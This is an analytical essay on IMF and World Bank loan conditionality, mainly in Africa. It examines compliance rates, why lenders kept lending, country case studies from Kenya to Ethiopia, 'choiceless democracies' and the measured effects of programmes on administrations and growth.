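In 2020 Flentø and Simao expected gas to replace aid within a decade. Insurgent attacks delayed the projects, which will now contribute significantly to the budget only in the 2030s, according to Club of Mozambique's *Mozambique eyes debt talks after new IMF programme, President says* (2026). The IMF had approved a new programme in 2022, but in April 2025 it and the government agreed to drop the remaining reviews, and the government asked for another programme. In January 2026 President Daniel Chapo said he would renegotiate the country's debts only after reaching an agreement with the IMF. Mozambique's $900 million bond then yielded about 14 per cent, which suggests that some investors already expected to lose money.

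In the spring of 2026 the government repaid everything it owed the IMF ahead of schedule, about $699 million by the finance ministry's count. "The dignity of a people has no price," Chapo said, as reported in Club of Mozambique's *Mozambique seeks new IMF programme after early debt repayment*. The consultancy Oxford Economics called the payment "a sign of desperation" and a bid for a new loan, Club of Mozambique reported. The consultancy's description fits better, because within days the government was in Washington asking for a new programme. The repayment equalled a fifth of the country's net foreign reserves in May, which allAfrica's *Mozambique* (2026) put at $3.5 billion.

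A Fund mission spent ten days in Maputo in September, when the Fund was pressing the government to stop running up debt and cut the wage bill. According to allAfrica, the government owed suppliers $1.3 billion, but the day before the talks began it confirmed that it was resuming the civil service promotions it had stopped in 2022, which would raise the wage bill. Later that month Moody's cut the country's credit rating to Caa3, close to the bottom of its scale. Aid had largely stopped, and the Bank, one of the few remaining funders, had recently given $35 million for medicines, allAfrica reported.

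At the end of June public debt was about $17.9 billion, or 75.9 per cent of national output. The government had expected the Fund to decide on a new loan in early November, but on 24 November the government's spokesman said the decision had been delayed until the first half of December, according to The Rio Times' *Mozambique IMF Decision Slips to December* (2026). He blamed the Fund's internal procedures and said the talks had gone well. Neither side had published the loan's size or conditions, and under Chapo's timetable the talks with other creditors also had to wait.

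## How governments complied, evaded and refused

Lenders could often get a finance minister to sign an agreement, but they relied on officials in the borrowing country to sell the company, dismiss the staff or free the price of maize, and many of those officials never did. This is a serious objection to the idea that lenders controlled economic policy. Williams argues that donors' aims for development and good government increasingly "trumped" concern for sovereignty, but demands that were never carried out did little to override sovereignty. The World Bank itself concluded in 1994, after studying 29 African countries, that most had not substantially implemented structural adjustment, as Lewis (1996) notes in *Economic Reform and Political Transition in Africa*.

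### How much governments carried out

*Aid and Power* (1991), by Paul Mosley, Jane Harrigan and John Toye, was one of the first systematic attempts to measure compliance with loan conditions. It compared the conditions of World Bank adjustment loans in nine countries with what the governments had done, and found that they had carried out little more than half. It also distinguished between resisting a policy during negotiations and obstructing it afterwards. Nyerere resisted openly in 1979, but obstruction was much more common, because by then a government had already received some of the money.

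The fullest evidence on the Fund's structural conditions comes from the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2007). Using the Fund's records of 7,139 structural conditions in 216 programmes approved between 1995 and 2004, it found that governments met 54 per cent of the conditions on time. For a smaller sample of 43 programmes, the evaluators also graded each condition by its "structural depth", meaning how much lasting change it would bring if the government carried it out.

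| Depth | Example | Share of conditions | Met on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Send a draft law on financial disclosure to parliament (Moldova) | 43% | 53% |
| Limited | Audit the civil service (Côte d'Ivoire) | 53% | 56% |
| High | Privatise the Uganda Development Bank | 4% | 32% |

Governments missed almost half of even the easy conditions. They met fewer than a third of the deep ones, though that figure is based on only 44 conditions.

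The 54 per cent compliance rate excludes prior actions, which governments meet almost by definition, and programmes that had broken down. Including prior actions would raise it to about two-thirds, while including the broken-down programmes would bring it below half. Governments met about half of the missed conditions late or in part, so they ignored roughly a quarter of all conditions.

Compliance with macroeconomic conditions, such as limits on credit and the deficit, was above 80 per cent. This weakens the objection considerably, because those limits largely fixed the budget. Governments complied much less with conditions that required reforms to the state itself.

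The evaluators found that governments continued reforming in the same field after the programme in about 55 per cent of cases. The rate was almost the same whether they had met the original structural condition, met it late or ignored it. Mozambique met about 80 per cent of its structural conditions, one of the highest rates, but it was also very good at satisfying donors on paper.

*Unimplementable by design?* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021) examines whole programmes instead of single conditions. For 668 Fund programmes approved between 1980 and 2009, it compares the planned date of each review with the date the Fund completed it. A programme counts as interrupted if a review was more than 90 days late for an ordinary loan, was more than 180 days late for a longer programme, or never took place. By this test, 371 programmes (56 per cent) were interrupted, and 241 of them never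 resumed.

The same researchers later counted 512 interruptions in 763 programmes from 1980 to 2015, or 67 per cent, in *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap*. This count has 95 more programmes than the earlier one but 141 more interrupted ones, so the two must differ in their definitions or data as well as their dates. It seems safe to say that more than half of all programmes stopped at some point. Some may have stopped for reasons that had little to do with disobedience, such as a change of leadership or an administrative delay.

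Reinsberg, Kentikelenis and Stubbs (2018), in *Unimplementable by design?*, an earlier draft of the 2021 study, also tracked waivers. The Fund waived about 5 per cent of binding structural conditions in the mid-1980s and about 30 per cent in the mid-2000s. The share for macroeconomic conditions mostly stayed below 5 per cent. By the draft's count, governments faced an average of 26.3 conditions in 1999 and implemented 24.2 of them. This can overstate compliance, because the draft treats every binding condition without a waiver as met, and a programme that has broken down needs no waivers.

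### Too many conditions or too little support at home

Researchers disagree about why programmes failed. In 2000 the economists David Dollar and Jakob Svensson published a study of about 220 adjustment programmes supported by the World Bank. A few facts about domestic politics, such as whether voters had elected the government and how stable it was, correctly predicted success or failure about three-quarters of the time. The number of conditions and the effort Bank staff spent preparing a loan made no difference. On this evidence, lenders could choose governments that already wanted reform, but could not use loans to get reform from unwilling ones.

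The 2021 study of the Fund found almost the reverse. None of its measures of domestic politics predicted whether a programme would break down permanently. However, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of conditions went with a rise of at least 2.4 per cent in the likelihood of a permanent breakdown.

This could be misleading if the Fund gives longer lists to governments that were going to fail anyway. Reinsberg and colleagues therefore looked at years when the Fund had many borrowers, and compared countries that usually received long lists with countries that usually received short ones. The estimated effect grew to at least 11.5 per cent. The method assumes that nothing else about those years hurt the countries with long lists more. The researchers think this very likely, but a world recession might have hurt those countries more.

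The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the conflict. Dollar and Svensson used the Bank's own ratings of whether a programme had succeeded, while the later researchers recorded whether the Fund's reviews had stopped. A government with little support at home might obtain its waivers, draw the whole loan and change almost nothing. Its programme would count as a failure in the first study and a success in the second.

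The Fund's evaluators found that governments met a smaller share of conditions when programmes covered more policy areas, but that the number of conditions did not affect the share. This was because a finance ministry could keep track of many conditions in its own field but had trouble getting other ministries to act. Long lists of conditions could still cause programmes to break down. If each binding condition carried an independent 2 per cent risk of a breach that the Fund would not excuse, a programme with 20 conditions would have a 33 per cent chance of at least one such breach, and a programme with 40 would have a 55 per cent chance.

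Fund staff had reasons to write long lists of conditions. The department responsible for the country drafted the programme, and other departments could add conditions on their own subjects. According to a former mission chief, staff avoided taking disagreements to senior management because doing so hurt their reputations, so they usually settled them by asking more of the borrower. Staff told the Fund's evaluators that the system "rewarded toughness more than realism". A failed programme did them little harm. One Fund programme in Indonesia had 117 conditions, and the Fund's historian, James Boughton, later said "everybody recognized it was impossible".

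A government in urgent need of money could sign such a list because it expected the Fund to waive the worst parts later. But a government that has promised more than anyone could deliver is always in breach of some condition, and Fund staff decide which breaches matter. An impossible list can therefore leave a government more dependent on the Fund's goodwill than a short, strict one would.

The Fund has since shortened its lists of conditions. *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (Kincaid 2018) reports that programmes between 2010 and 2017 averaged six structural conditions per completed review, about a third fewer than in 2003 to 2007, and that compliance improved modestly. The number began to rise again after 2011. In March and April 2026 the Fund held a public consultation for its first review of conditionality since the pandemic (IMF 2026).

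### Partial reform

Governments could also choose which parts of a programme to carry out. The political scientist Nicolas van de Walle, in a 2001 book on African economies, argued that many rulers had settled into partial reform, cutting public services while keeping the benefits the state gave their supporters.

Credit ceilings made it fairly easy for governments to comply while protecting their supporters, because the ceilings didn't specify what to cut. A minister could meet the ceiling by cutting medicines and road repairs or by cutting official cars, foreign travel and jobs for party members. But villagers who lose a clinic are less likely to overthrow a president than officers or party bosses who lose their income. In van de Walle's account, cabinets in the region grew while services shrank. Donors then paid for many of the clinics and schools themselves, which spared rulers some of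 the political damage from the cuts.

Structural reforms could serve the same purpose if the government controlled how they were carried out. A ruler who had to sell a state company could sell it to an ally, as Frelimo often did in Mozambique. He could also delay the sale, keep the jobs in the meantime and offer the sale again in the next round of talks.

The compliance figures fit this argument. Governments met most of the spending and credit limits, which let them choose who lost out, but carried out few of the reforms that would have permanently changed the state. The figures do not prove that patronage was the cause, however. Deep reforms often needed a vote in parliament or the co-operation of several ministries, so even a government that intended to carry them out could easily miss the deadline. The problem was also not peculiar to African rulers, since the Fund's evaluators covered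 Croatia and Ecuador too, and both met fewer than a third of their structural conditions.

Partial reform complicates the objection to outside control. A president who defies the lenders to protect his patronage keeps some control over policy, but the sick and the unemployed gain nothing from his defiance.

### Why lenders kept paying

Lenders knew about the broken promises and often went on lending, partly because of how they judged their own work. Fraser (2006), in *Aid-Recipient Sovereignity in Global Governance*, points out that the Bank had to consider how fast it paid out money, its profits and the repayment of its loans, as well as reform. An official who cancelled a loan had less lending to show for the year.

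Earlier loans also made it harder for the lenders to refuse new ones. The Fund and the Bank would not postpone repayment, so a country with no other source of dollars might need a new loan to repay an old one. A lender that refused risked having to report a default.

Powerful members sometimes wanted the Fund to be lenient with their allies. In a 2004 study of Africa, the political scientist Randall Stone found that when the Fund suspended a programme, countries with influence in the United States or with their former colonial powers regained access to loans sooner. An article in The Conversation by the researchers who counted interruptions likewise reports that allies of powerful donors carry out less of their programmes and regain access to Fund loans much faster. The 2021 study found no significant link between voting with the United States at the United Nations and a permanent breakdown.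 These results are compatible, because allies' programmes might break down as often as other countries' but restart sooner.

A game with invented numbers shows how this undermines a condition. The government first decides whether to reform. The lender sees its choice and then either pays the next instalment or stops paying. The government gains 8 from the instalment and loses 4 in support if it reforms. The lender gains 6 from the reform. It loses 5 if it stops paying, because the country may default on its earlier loans, and it loses 2 in wasted money and embarrassment if it pays for a reform that never happened. Each cell lists the government's result first.

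| | Lender pays | Lender stops |
|---|---|---|
| Government reforms | 4, 6 | −4, 1 |
| Government does not reform | 8, −2 | 0, −5 |

The lender threatens to stop paying if the government does not reform. But if the government does not reform, the lender would lose 5 by stopping and only 2 by paying, so it pays. The government can work this out in advance, so it does not reform and gets 8 instead of the 4 it would get by reforming.

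Now suppose the country owes the lender very little, so the lender would lose only 1 by ending its loans, compared with 2 by continuing them. Its threat to stop lending becomes believable. The government gets 4 if it reforms and 0 if it refuses, so it reforms. A heavy debt to the Fund and the Bank can thus give a government some protection from their conditions, even though the same debt is why it needs these lenders.

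Even a believable threat to withhold money fails if the reform would lose the government too much support. If that loss is worth 10, reforming would leave the government with −2, and it would do better to refuse and lose the money. Nyerere seems to have judged the Fund's terms in roughly this way in 1979.

The Fund stopped hundreds of programmes, so the game is too pessimistic in predicting that a lender with a lot at stake will always pay. Governments could not be sure whether the Fund would stop payments, and in this example a government should reform if it thinks the chance of a stoppage is above one half. Fraser, following Mosley and his colleagues, describes aid as a series of rounds in which the two sides reach an agreement, the government carries out part of it and they negotiate again. A lender might therefore stop payments one year so that borrowers would believe its threats the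 next, but a government that had escaped punishment three times had good reason to expect to escape again.

### Kenya, Tanzania and Zambia

Kenya is the best-known example of a government that was paid more than once for the same promise. The economist Paul Collier complained in 1997 that over fifteen years the Kenyan government had sold one agricultural reform to the Bank four times, reversing it each time after receiving the money. The reform would have freed the grain trade, in which a state board bought and sold maize at official prices. The board was useful to President Daniel arap Moi because it supported large maize growers in his home region and gave the government control over food.

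Kenya was also useful to the West because it was a stable, friendly country near the Gulf and let American forces use the port of Mombasa. This probably made lenders more patient in the 1980s. They became stricter after the Cold War, and in 1997 the Fund suspended a loan over corruption. By then Kenya had largely freed the maize trade, after more than a decade of delay, but it remained dependent on the lenders. It had 13 Fund programmes between 1980 and 2015, while the average borrower had six.

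Tanzania refused the Fund's terms rather than promising to carry them out and then reversing. It held out for most of the period from 1979 to 1986 because the Nordic countries and other donors kept funding it, and because Nyerere had enough authority at home to ask people to accept shortages. Once those donors sided with the Fund, Tanzania had to settle on much the same terms he had resisted. Refusing had delayed the settlement, but in the meantime the economy had weakened and the need for foreign exchange had grown.

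Zambia tried to comply with the Fund before breaking with it. In December 1986 the government removed a subsidy on maize meal, and the price of the better grade more than doubled. Riots in the mining towns killed at least fifteen people, and President Kenneth Kaunda restored the subsidy. On 1 May 1987 he abandoned the Fund's programme. He fixed the exchange rate, brought back price controls and limited debt payments to 10 per cent of the export earnings left after essential imports.

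Kaunda's break with the Fund had more popular support than the programme, but Zambia had few means to sustain it. The country earned nearly all its foreign exchange from copper, its reserves were very low and it was behind on its payments to the Fund. Donors held back aid. The economy did better in 1988, when the harvest was good, but imports remained scarce. In 1989 the government devalued, lifted most price controls and began to repair relations with the Fund. Another increase in the price of maize meal led to more deadly riots in June 1990. For three years the break had delayed the measure people hated most, but it had not ended Zambia's dependence on its lenders.

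### Botswana and Ethiopia

Botswana avoided the Fund's conditions because it did not need the Fund's loans. It became one of the world's largest diamond producers after independence, and its government saved much of the income as foreign reserves. When diamond sales collapsed in 1981, officials devalued the currency and cut spending. These measures resembled parts of a Fund programme, but the government chose them itself and decided when to end them, and the Fund had no loan instalment to withhold.

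Botswana also took a good deal of aid, especially in its early years. Its planning ministry decided which projects belonged in the national plan and turned down some that did not, partly to avoid running costs it could not afford. Diamond revenue made it easier to refuse. But several other countries with valuable minerals, such as Zambia and Zaire, ended up in debt, so careful officials and leaders who accepted limits on spending must have mattered too.

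Ethiopia is the more instructive case because it had no comparable income. It borrowed from the Fund in the 1990s but refused to open its banks to foreign owners and kept land in state hands. Joseph Stiglitz, then the Bank's chief economist, later wrote that the Fund suspended a programme in 1997 even though inflation was low and the economy was growing. Among other things, the government had refused to open up the financial system and had repaid an American bank early without consulting the Fund. Stiglitz took up Ethiopia's case in Washington, and lending resumed. His account is one-sided, since he was a participant and a fierce critic of the Fund, but Ethiopia did keep foreign banks out for decades.

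Ethiopia's ruling party had won a civil war in 1991, and its leaders agreed on what they wanted. Prime Minister Meles Zenawi could debate economics in detail with visiting officials. Western governments also valued Ethiopia as a partner in a region that included Somalia and Sudan. Ethiopia had more arguments than official alternatives to offer its donors, but the dispute between the World Bank's chief economist and the IMF gave it an ally inside the Bank.

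Ethiopia lost much of this freedom when it ran out of foreign exchange. It missed a payment on its international bond in December 2023. In July 2024 it let its currency float, a step it had long resisted, and the Fund approved a loan of about $3.4 billion the same day. Later that year it passed a law admitting foreign banks.

### What gave governments bargaining strength

The five countries differed in what they could use against a lender.

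| Country | Main strengths | Main weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Strategic value; skill at delay | Repeated need for loans | Delayed reform for over a decade |
| Tanzania | Nordic aid; Nyerere's authority | No reserves | Refused until donors changed sides |
| Zambia | Popular anger at food prices | Arrears and reliance on copper | Broke away, then returned |
| Botswana | Large reserves; able planners | Reliance on diamonds | Chose its own adjustment |
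| Ethiopia | United leadership; strategic value | Little foreign exchange | Kept control of banks and land until the 2020s |

Reserves seem to have mattered most, because they let a government reject an offer and still pay for imports. In the study of 668 programmes, low or falling reserves made a permanent breakdown more likely, while an index of the state's administrative capacity had no significant effect. The study covers which programmes broke down, not who controlled policy, but it suggests that countries without reserves got into trouble however capable their officials were.

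Strategic value was a less reliable source of bargaining power. After Bolivia's revolution of 1952, the United States gave it more aid per head than any other country between 1953 and 1961, mainly to keep it away from the Soviet bloc. But the United States also bought half of Bolivia's tin, its main export. When tin prices became unstable, Bolivia had to compensate American investors and adopt an oil code written by lawyers paid with American aid. Fraser presents this as a case of donor pressure. It shows that a government can need money too badly to refuse a donor's terms, even when the donor considers it too important to abandon.

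Poor countries benefited from rivalry between donors only while it lasted. Fraser thinks their bargaining power peaked in the decades before 1980, when both superpowers courted them and rich countries worried about access to raw materials. Rich governments later stopped believing that poor countries could hurt them. Donors' coordination meetings weakened the rivalry further.

Domestic support helped Nyerere and Meles to refuse, because they could expect their supporters to put up with the consequences. In Zambia, the resistance came from the public rather than the government. Kaunda could truthfully tell the Fund that cutting the subsidy would cause riots, but he still lacked the dollars to do anything else.

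### Control or the power to obstruct

Evasion preserved some control over policy when a government wanted to keep what it already had, because obstructing change was enough to get the policy it preferred. Moi wanted a state maize board and kept one for years by doing nothing. Mozambique and Ethiopia lost little foreign exchange by refusing to sell land.

Governments could reject a lender's programme more easily than they could pay for a new one. Kaunda could abolish the Fund's programme in a speech, but his own needed spare parts, fertiliser and fuel. Tanzania could reject a devaluation and still be unable to supply its shops. Even when lenders could not make a government carry out their plan, they could usually prevent it from carrying out a very different one. Mozambique's revival of its cashew factories was an exception, which officials achieved partly by keeping quiet.

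Evasion could also make it harder for a government to refuse the Fund later. Reinsberg and colleagues describe a "dependency trap", in which a programme breaks down, investors lose confidence, borrowing elsewhere becomes more expensive and the government returns to the Fund. They find that an interruption lowers a country's rating among institutional investors by up to 1.77 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and raises the interest premium on bonds in a group of 30 emerging economies. They rely on earlier research for the claim that expensive borrowing leads governments back to the Fund.

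The trap explains less about the poorest African countries in the 1980s, which could hardly sell bonds anyway. They returned to negotiations for a simpler reason, which was that interrupting a programme left them with the old debts, no new instalment and often no debt relief from the Paris Club. By the time a government resumed talks, it usually had less foreign exchange than when it broke them off.

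## Effects on elections, administrations and living standards

Many of the governments that went back to the Fund in the 1990s had just won free elections. Voters in Zambia and Malawi removed presidents who had ruled since independence, and the winners then adopted the same kind of economic programme as other governments in the region. The programme's effects on elections, on state administrations, and on people's incomes and health are separate matters, and the evidence on each is of a different kind.

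### Choiceless democracies

In 1999 the economist Thandika Mkandawire called such countries "choiceless democracies", because people could vote but not change economic policy. He explains how this came about in *Disempowering New Democracies and the Persistence of Poverty* (2006).

A new government usually inherited an economy in crisis, and some outgoing rulers had made the crisis worse. Malawi's old regime had long been careful with money, but it went on a spending spree before the 1994 election, which widened the deficit and weakened the currency. The winners of such elections had to ask the lenders in Washington for help and accept their conditions, whatever they had promised voters. In Peru, Alberto Fujimori won the presidency against an opponent who proposed economic "shock treatment", then adopted it himself. He blamed the state of the treasury, but Mkandawire thinks pressure from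 the lenders may have been the real reason.

Mkandawire also describes a "policy lock-up", in which rulers put decisions out of parliament's reach shortly before or after the first free vote. His main example is the central bank. A dictator can dismiss the bank's governor whatever the law says, so legal independence matters only once elected politicians might want cheaper credit. Central banks became much more independent in the 1990s, when many countries were becoming democracies, which Mkandawire does not regard as a coincidence. In Africa Is a Country's *Diagnosing neopatrimonialism* (2019), he added that the banks were independent only of national institutions; they still had to keep to the Fund's credit ceilings.

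The evidence for this is thin. Mkandawire cites a 1993 study by Alex Cukierman and colleagues which found that, outside the rich countries, central banks were most independent under authoritarian regimes. The study judged independence largely by how long governors kept their jobs. Mkandawire objects that a governor may last because he is loyal. Under Malawi's dictator, Hastings Banda, the long-serving head of the reserve bank was a close relative of Banda's mistress. This is a good objection to the measure, but Mkandawire has little evidence of his own beyond the timing. Britain and Japan also made their central banks independent in the late 1990s, without any Fund programme, so the lenders cannot have been the only cause.

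Elected governments also had to reassure private investors, who could take their money elsewhere. Parties with a radical past had to do the most to reassure them. When South Africa's government chose Tito Mboweni, a left-winger, to run the reserve bank, he spent a year understudying the outgoing governor while a costly publicity campaign tried to convince the markets that he had changed his views. Research that Mkandawire cites found that credit ratings in developing countries fell and borrowing costs rose around elections, so simply holding an election could cost a government money.

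From 1999, governments that wanted debt relief had to write poverty reduction strategies in consultation with their citizens. According to Mkandawire, the process systematically bypassed elected bodies in favour of selected charities and left only minor matters for discussion. The Fund and the Bank admitted in a 2001 review that trade policy and privatisation were sometimes "not even on the table".

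Mkandawire gives figures for how well 115 countries turned their national income into long lives, literacy and schooling.

| Political system | Countries | Good results | Middling results | Poor results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | 58 | 16% | 26% | 59% |
| New democracy | 32 | 22% | 47% | 31% |
| Old democracy | 25 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

New democracies did worse than old ones, as his argument predicts, but far better than authoritarian states. Voters may have had more influence than "choiceless" implies, or the countries that became democracies may have been better run to begin with.

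He also accepts that some obstacles were domestic. The poor were badly organised, new parties had little practice in building coalitions, and business owners had easy access to ministers. Some new leaders relied on economists because patronage had discredited the previous regime, and some rushed through unpopular reforms while they themselves were still popular. In those cases governments chose the policies themselves, without giving voters a choice. By 2021 people were using the phrase more loosely, to describe their frustration that living conditions stayed the same when governments changed, according to Emerald Expert Briefings' *Africa faces the challenge of ‘choiceless democracy’* (2021).

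### Kenya's tax protests

Mkandawire warned that if parliaments had nothing important to decide, people would take their struggles outside them. Something like this happened in Kenya in 2024.

Kenya's president, William Ruto, had won the 2022 election as the champion of people who live from small trades and casual work. His government was borrowing from the Fund under a programme that required a smaller deficit, and in 2024 it sent parliament a finance bill meant to raise about 346 billion shillings ($2.7 billion). The government chose the taxes, but it needed the revenue to meet the programme's targets. Young Kenyans organised protests online, and many of their placards attacked the Fund as well as Ruto. On 25 June parliament passed the bill by 195 votes to 106. Protesters broke into the parliament building, and police shot at them. The next day Ruto refused to sign the bill. The national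 human rights commission later counted at least 60 deaths in that year's protests.

Kenyans were therefore able to stop a tax plan linked to a Fund programme, which counts against the strictest reading of Mkandawire's argument. But they did so through street protests in which many people were killed, after most of their elected representatives had voted for the plan.

The government still needed the money. In July Ruto proposed to cut spending by 177 billion shillings and borrow another 169 billion, and Moody's lowered Kenya's credit rating. The Fund completed its delayed reviews in October and paid about $606 million, although the bill had failed. In December a new law brought back some of the taxes. The following March, Kenya and the Fund abandoned the last review of the programme and Kenya asked for a new one, which it had not obtained by the end of 2025. By then the government had sold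 a $1.5 billion bond at a yield of almost 10 per cent. The 2025 finance act avoided large tax increases, but protests returned that summer, this time mainly over police killings and Ruto's rule, and dozens more people died.

Ghana had gone through a similar episode thirty years earlier. In March 1995 its elected government introduced a value added tax of 17.5 per cent, a reform the lenders favoured. Large crowds protested in Accra in May, several demonstrators were killed, and the government withdrew the tax. It reintroduced the tax in 1998 at 10 per cent. The protests had won Ghanaians a delay and a lower rate, but protesters in both countries could only block a tax and had no comparable way to choose what would replace it.

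### Why borrowers look worse than other countries

Governments go to the Fund when they are already in trouble, so it is hard to tell what a programme did to a country. The crisis that led to the loan also affects growth, hospitals and the civil service. Easterly (2004), in *What did structural adjustment adjust*, compares borrowers to hospital patients, who are sicker than people in the street even though the hospital did not make them ill.

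Suppose that healthy economies grow by 3 per cent a year, economies in crisis shrink by 2 per cent, and a Fund programme adds 1 percentage point. If only countries in crisis borrow, the borrowers will shrink by 1 per cent while the others grow by 3. Anyone who simply compared the two groups would conclude that the programme had cut growth by 4 percentage points, when it had raised it by 1. Comparing a country with its own past can mislead in the opposite direction, because governments often borrow in their worst year and some of the recovery, such as a better harvest after a drought, would have happened without the loan.

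Researchers can compare borrowers with countries in similar difficulty that did not borrow, but the statistics do not capture some differences between them. A government determined to reform, for example, might be more likely to sign an agreement, and its economy might also be more likely to grow. Many studies therefore look for something that affects a country's chance of a loan but has no other effect on the outcome being studied. Some use how often the country votes with the major powers at the United Nations, since those powers' allies get easier treatment from the Fund. This method is reliable only if such votes have no separate connection with growth, such as through trade or aid.

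### Effects on administrations

*The World System and the Hollowing Out of State Capacity* (Reinsberg, Kentikelenis and colleagues, 2019) tried to solve this problem for the quality of state administration. It used data on 141 developing countries from 1985 to 2014, grouped into three-year periods. Its main measure was the bureaucracy rating from the International Country Risk Guide, a commercial service, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Civil services rate higher if they have expertise, recruit and train properly, and keep working when governments change.

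They used United Nations votes, earlier borrowing and the number of countries then under programmes to estimate how likely each country was to have a programme, and corrected their comparisons for this likelihood. They found no significant overall difference between countries with and without a programme.

They then compared programmes with more and fewer binding structural conditions. Because the Fund might have set more conditions for countries with weak administrations, they used a method based on how many countries were borrowing at the time. They argue that the Fund sets more conditions when many countries need its money, because it has to protect its resources. Three of them later applied the same method to interrupted programmes.

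By this method, each extra structural condition lowered the rating by 1.24 points in the next period. Conditions on public sector jobs and pay had a larger estimated effect (4.49 points each), as did those on privatisation (up to 8.64). Targets for debt, deficits and inflation had no significant effect. The researchers argue that a government can meet a budget target while protecting the officials it depends on, whereas a structural condition may require it to cut their pay or close their ministry. Able officials then leave, and firms about to lose a subsidy or a tariff put more pressure on those who remain.

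Adding about 3.3 structural conditions, a rise of one standard deviation, lowers the rating of bureaucratic quality by about 4 points at first. Because administrations recover slowly, 78 per cent of any loss carries over into the next three-year period, when the extra conditions cause a further loss. In the long run the total loss approaches 18.4 points, almost a full standard deviation in the rating. But it would reach only about 10 points after nine years and 17 after thirty, even if the extra conditions stayed in force throughout, and few countries borrowed so continuously.

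The headline figure of 1.24 is also the largest of five estimates, the lowest of which is 0.99. It is the only one that meets the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the other four meet a weaker one. The ratings are judgements by analysts who work for investors. Mkandawire cites research which found that countries with higher governance scores in the same guide were worse at turning income into health and education. A fall in the rating may therefore matter less to people who use public services than to investors. However, if these analysts were biased, they would probably favour privatisation, so the fall in their ratings after privatisation conditions is striking.

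A second measure, from surveys of firms in 43 countries, does not rely on analysts. Each additional structural condition raised the share of firms reporting bribery by 2.7 percentage points. This evidence is weaker because there are only 125 observations, but it agrees with the first measure. Overall, the study gives fairly good support for the claim that structural conditions damaged administrations, but none for the claim that every Fund programme did. The damage also reduces a state's control of policy, since a ministry that has lost its best officials is less able to question a lender's next plan.

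### Effects on growth

The Fund and the Bank expected adjustment to restore growth. Przeworski and Vreeland (2000), two political scientists, concluded that Fund programmes lowered annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points for as long as a country remained under one. Their estimate allowed for both the government's decision to seek a loan and the Fund's decision to grant it. Countries grew faster after leaving a programme, but no faster than if they had never joined.

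Bas and Stone (2014), in *Adverse selection and growth under IMF programs*, use a model in which the government and the Fund each anticipate the other's actions. They argue that the governments keenest to borrow were those with the worst prospects, and that programmes helped growth on average after accounting for this. Both studies try to correct for selection but reach opposite conclusions, so at least one must rest on a wrong assumption about how countries come to borrow.

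Studies often disagree about how IMF programmes affect growth. Balima and Sokolova (2020), in *IMF Programs and Economic Growth*, collected 994 estimates from 36 studies. The average estimate was that a programme raised annual growth by 0.36 percentage points, but half the estimates were below 0.04. A few studies supplied many of the large positive results, so the averages change when every study gets roughly equal weight.

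| Estimates | Number | Average effect (points) | With studies weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 994 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Developing countries only | 607 | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Up to two years | 523 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Two to nine years | 318 | −0.07 | −0.21 |
| Ten years or more | 60 | 1.65 | 0.96 |
| At least one author from the Fund | 141 | 1.03 | 0.29 |

For developing countries, the effect is too close to zero to justify strong claims by either side. The results after ten years look much better, but there are few of them, and many other things can affect an economy in that time. Authors employed by the Fund report higher effects than outsiders do, and a modest gap remains after Balima and Sokolova adjust for differences in data and method. Balima and Sokolova found no consistent sign that researchers were suppressing unwelcome results.

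Dreher (2004) points out that loans, conditions and advice may also have had different effects. A programme could fail because its policies were bad, the government never carried them out, or there was too little money. Balima and Sokolova found only eight estimates of how compliance with the conditions affected growth. Their average is negative, but eight estimates are too few to show whether the policies worked.

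Easterly approached the selection problem by looking at countries that borrowed repeatedly. If a country kept taking adjustment loans, either the first had probably failed or the country needed several, in which case its economy should have improved with each one. Between 1980 and 1999 the twenty countries with the most adjustment loans from the Fund and the Bank received an average of 19 each. Their income per head grew by 0.1 per cent a year, compared with 0.3 per cent in all developing countries. In 1983 the Bank's central growth forecast for developing countries had been 3.3 per cent, and none of the twenty reached it.

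He then counted how many countries had at least one severe economic distortion, such as inflation above 40 per cent or a currency overvalued by more than 40 per cent. About half did, and the proportion was much the same however many loans they had received. Distortions became rarer everywhere over the two decades, but no faster in countries that borrowed more. The heavy borrowers' export prices fell relative to import prices by about 0.5 per cent a year, the same rate as everyone else's, so bad luck with export prices does not explain why they improved no faster.

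Easterly acknowledges that the heavy borrowers might have done even worse without the loans. He tests that idea against a 1992 World Bank study, which estimated that adjustment lending had raised growth by four percentage points in middle-income countries and two in poor ones. If that were right, Mexico's income per head would have shrunk by 3.6 per cent a year without its 20 loans and halved in two decades, which is hard to believe.

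In the 2002 working version of his paper, Easterly warns against confusing adjustment lending with adjustment policies. His results show that more loans did not bring better policies, but not that low inflation or a realistic exchange rate harmed growth. The case for adjustment depends mostly on those policies.

### The recoveries in Ghana and Uganda

The Bank made that case in *Adjustment in Africa*, its 1994 study of 29 countries. In the six countries that had improved their economic policies most, including Ghana, growth per head rose by almost two percentage points between the early and late 1980s, while in countries whose policies had got worse it fell. The comparison doesn't show whether better policy caused the growth or growing economies made good policy easier, but it is based on what governments did rather than how often they borrowed.

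Ghana's economy had been shrinking for most of a decade when Jerry Rawlings's government turned to the Fund in 1983. The official exchange rate was 2.75 cedis to the dollar, a small fraction of the black market rate, so cocoa farmers received very little for their crop and many smuggled it abroad. By 1986 the official rate was 90. The government raised the price it paid for cocoa, and official output almost doubled in five years. The economy grew by about 5 per cent a year for the rest of the decade. Some recovery was likely anyway, because 1983 had brought a severe drought, bush fires and the return of about a million Ghanaians expelled from Nigeria. But good weather alone would not have kept the economy growing for so long.

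Uganda is probably the Bank's best example of successful adjustment. Its income per head grew by 2.3 per cent a year between its first adjustment loan and 1999, the highest rate among Easterly's twelve African heavy borrowers. In official surveys, the share of Ugandans in poverty fell from 56 per cent in 1992 to about 34 per cent in 2000. Peace in most of the country and high coffee prices in the mid-1990s helped. Over the whole period, though, Uganda's export prices fell by 2.3 per cent a year relative to its import prices. Zambia's fell only slightly faster, and its income per head shrank by 2.1 per cent a year.

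Easterly is less impressed, because Uganda still had high inflation and a large black market in currency after 14 adjustment loans, and Ghana's inflation kept returning despite 26 loans. Both countries also entered the debt relief scheme for heavily indebted poor countries, as did nearly all the other poor countries that had borrowed most for adjustment. Both received a great deal of aid, so it is hard to separate its effect on growth from that of the policies.

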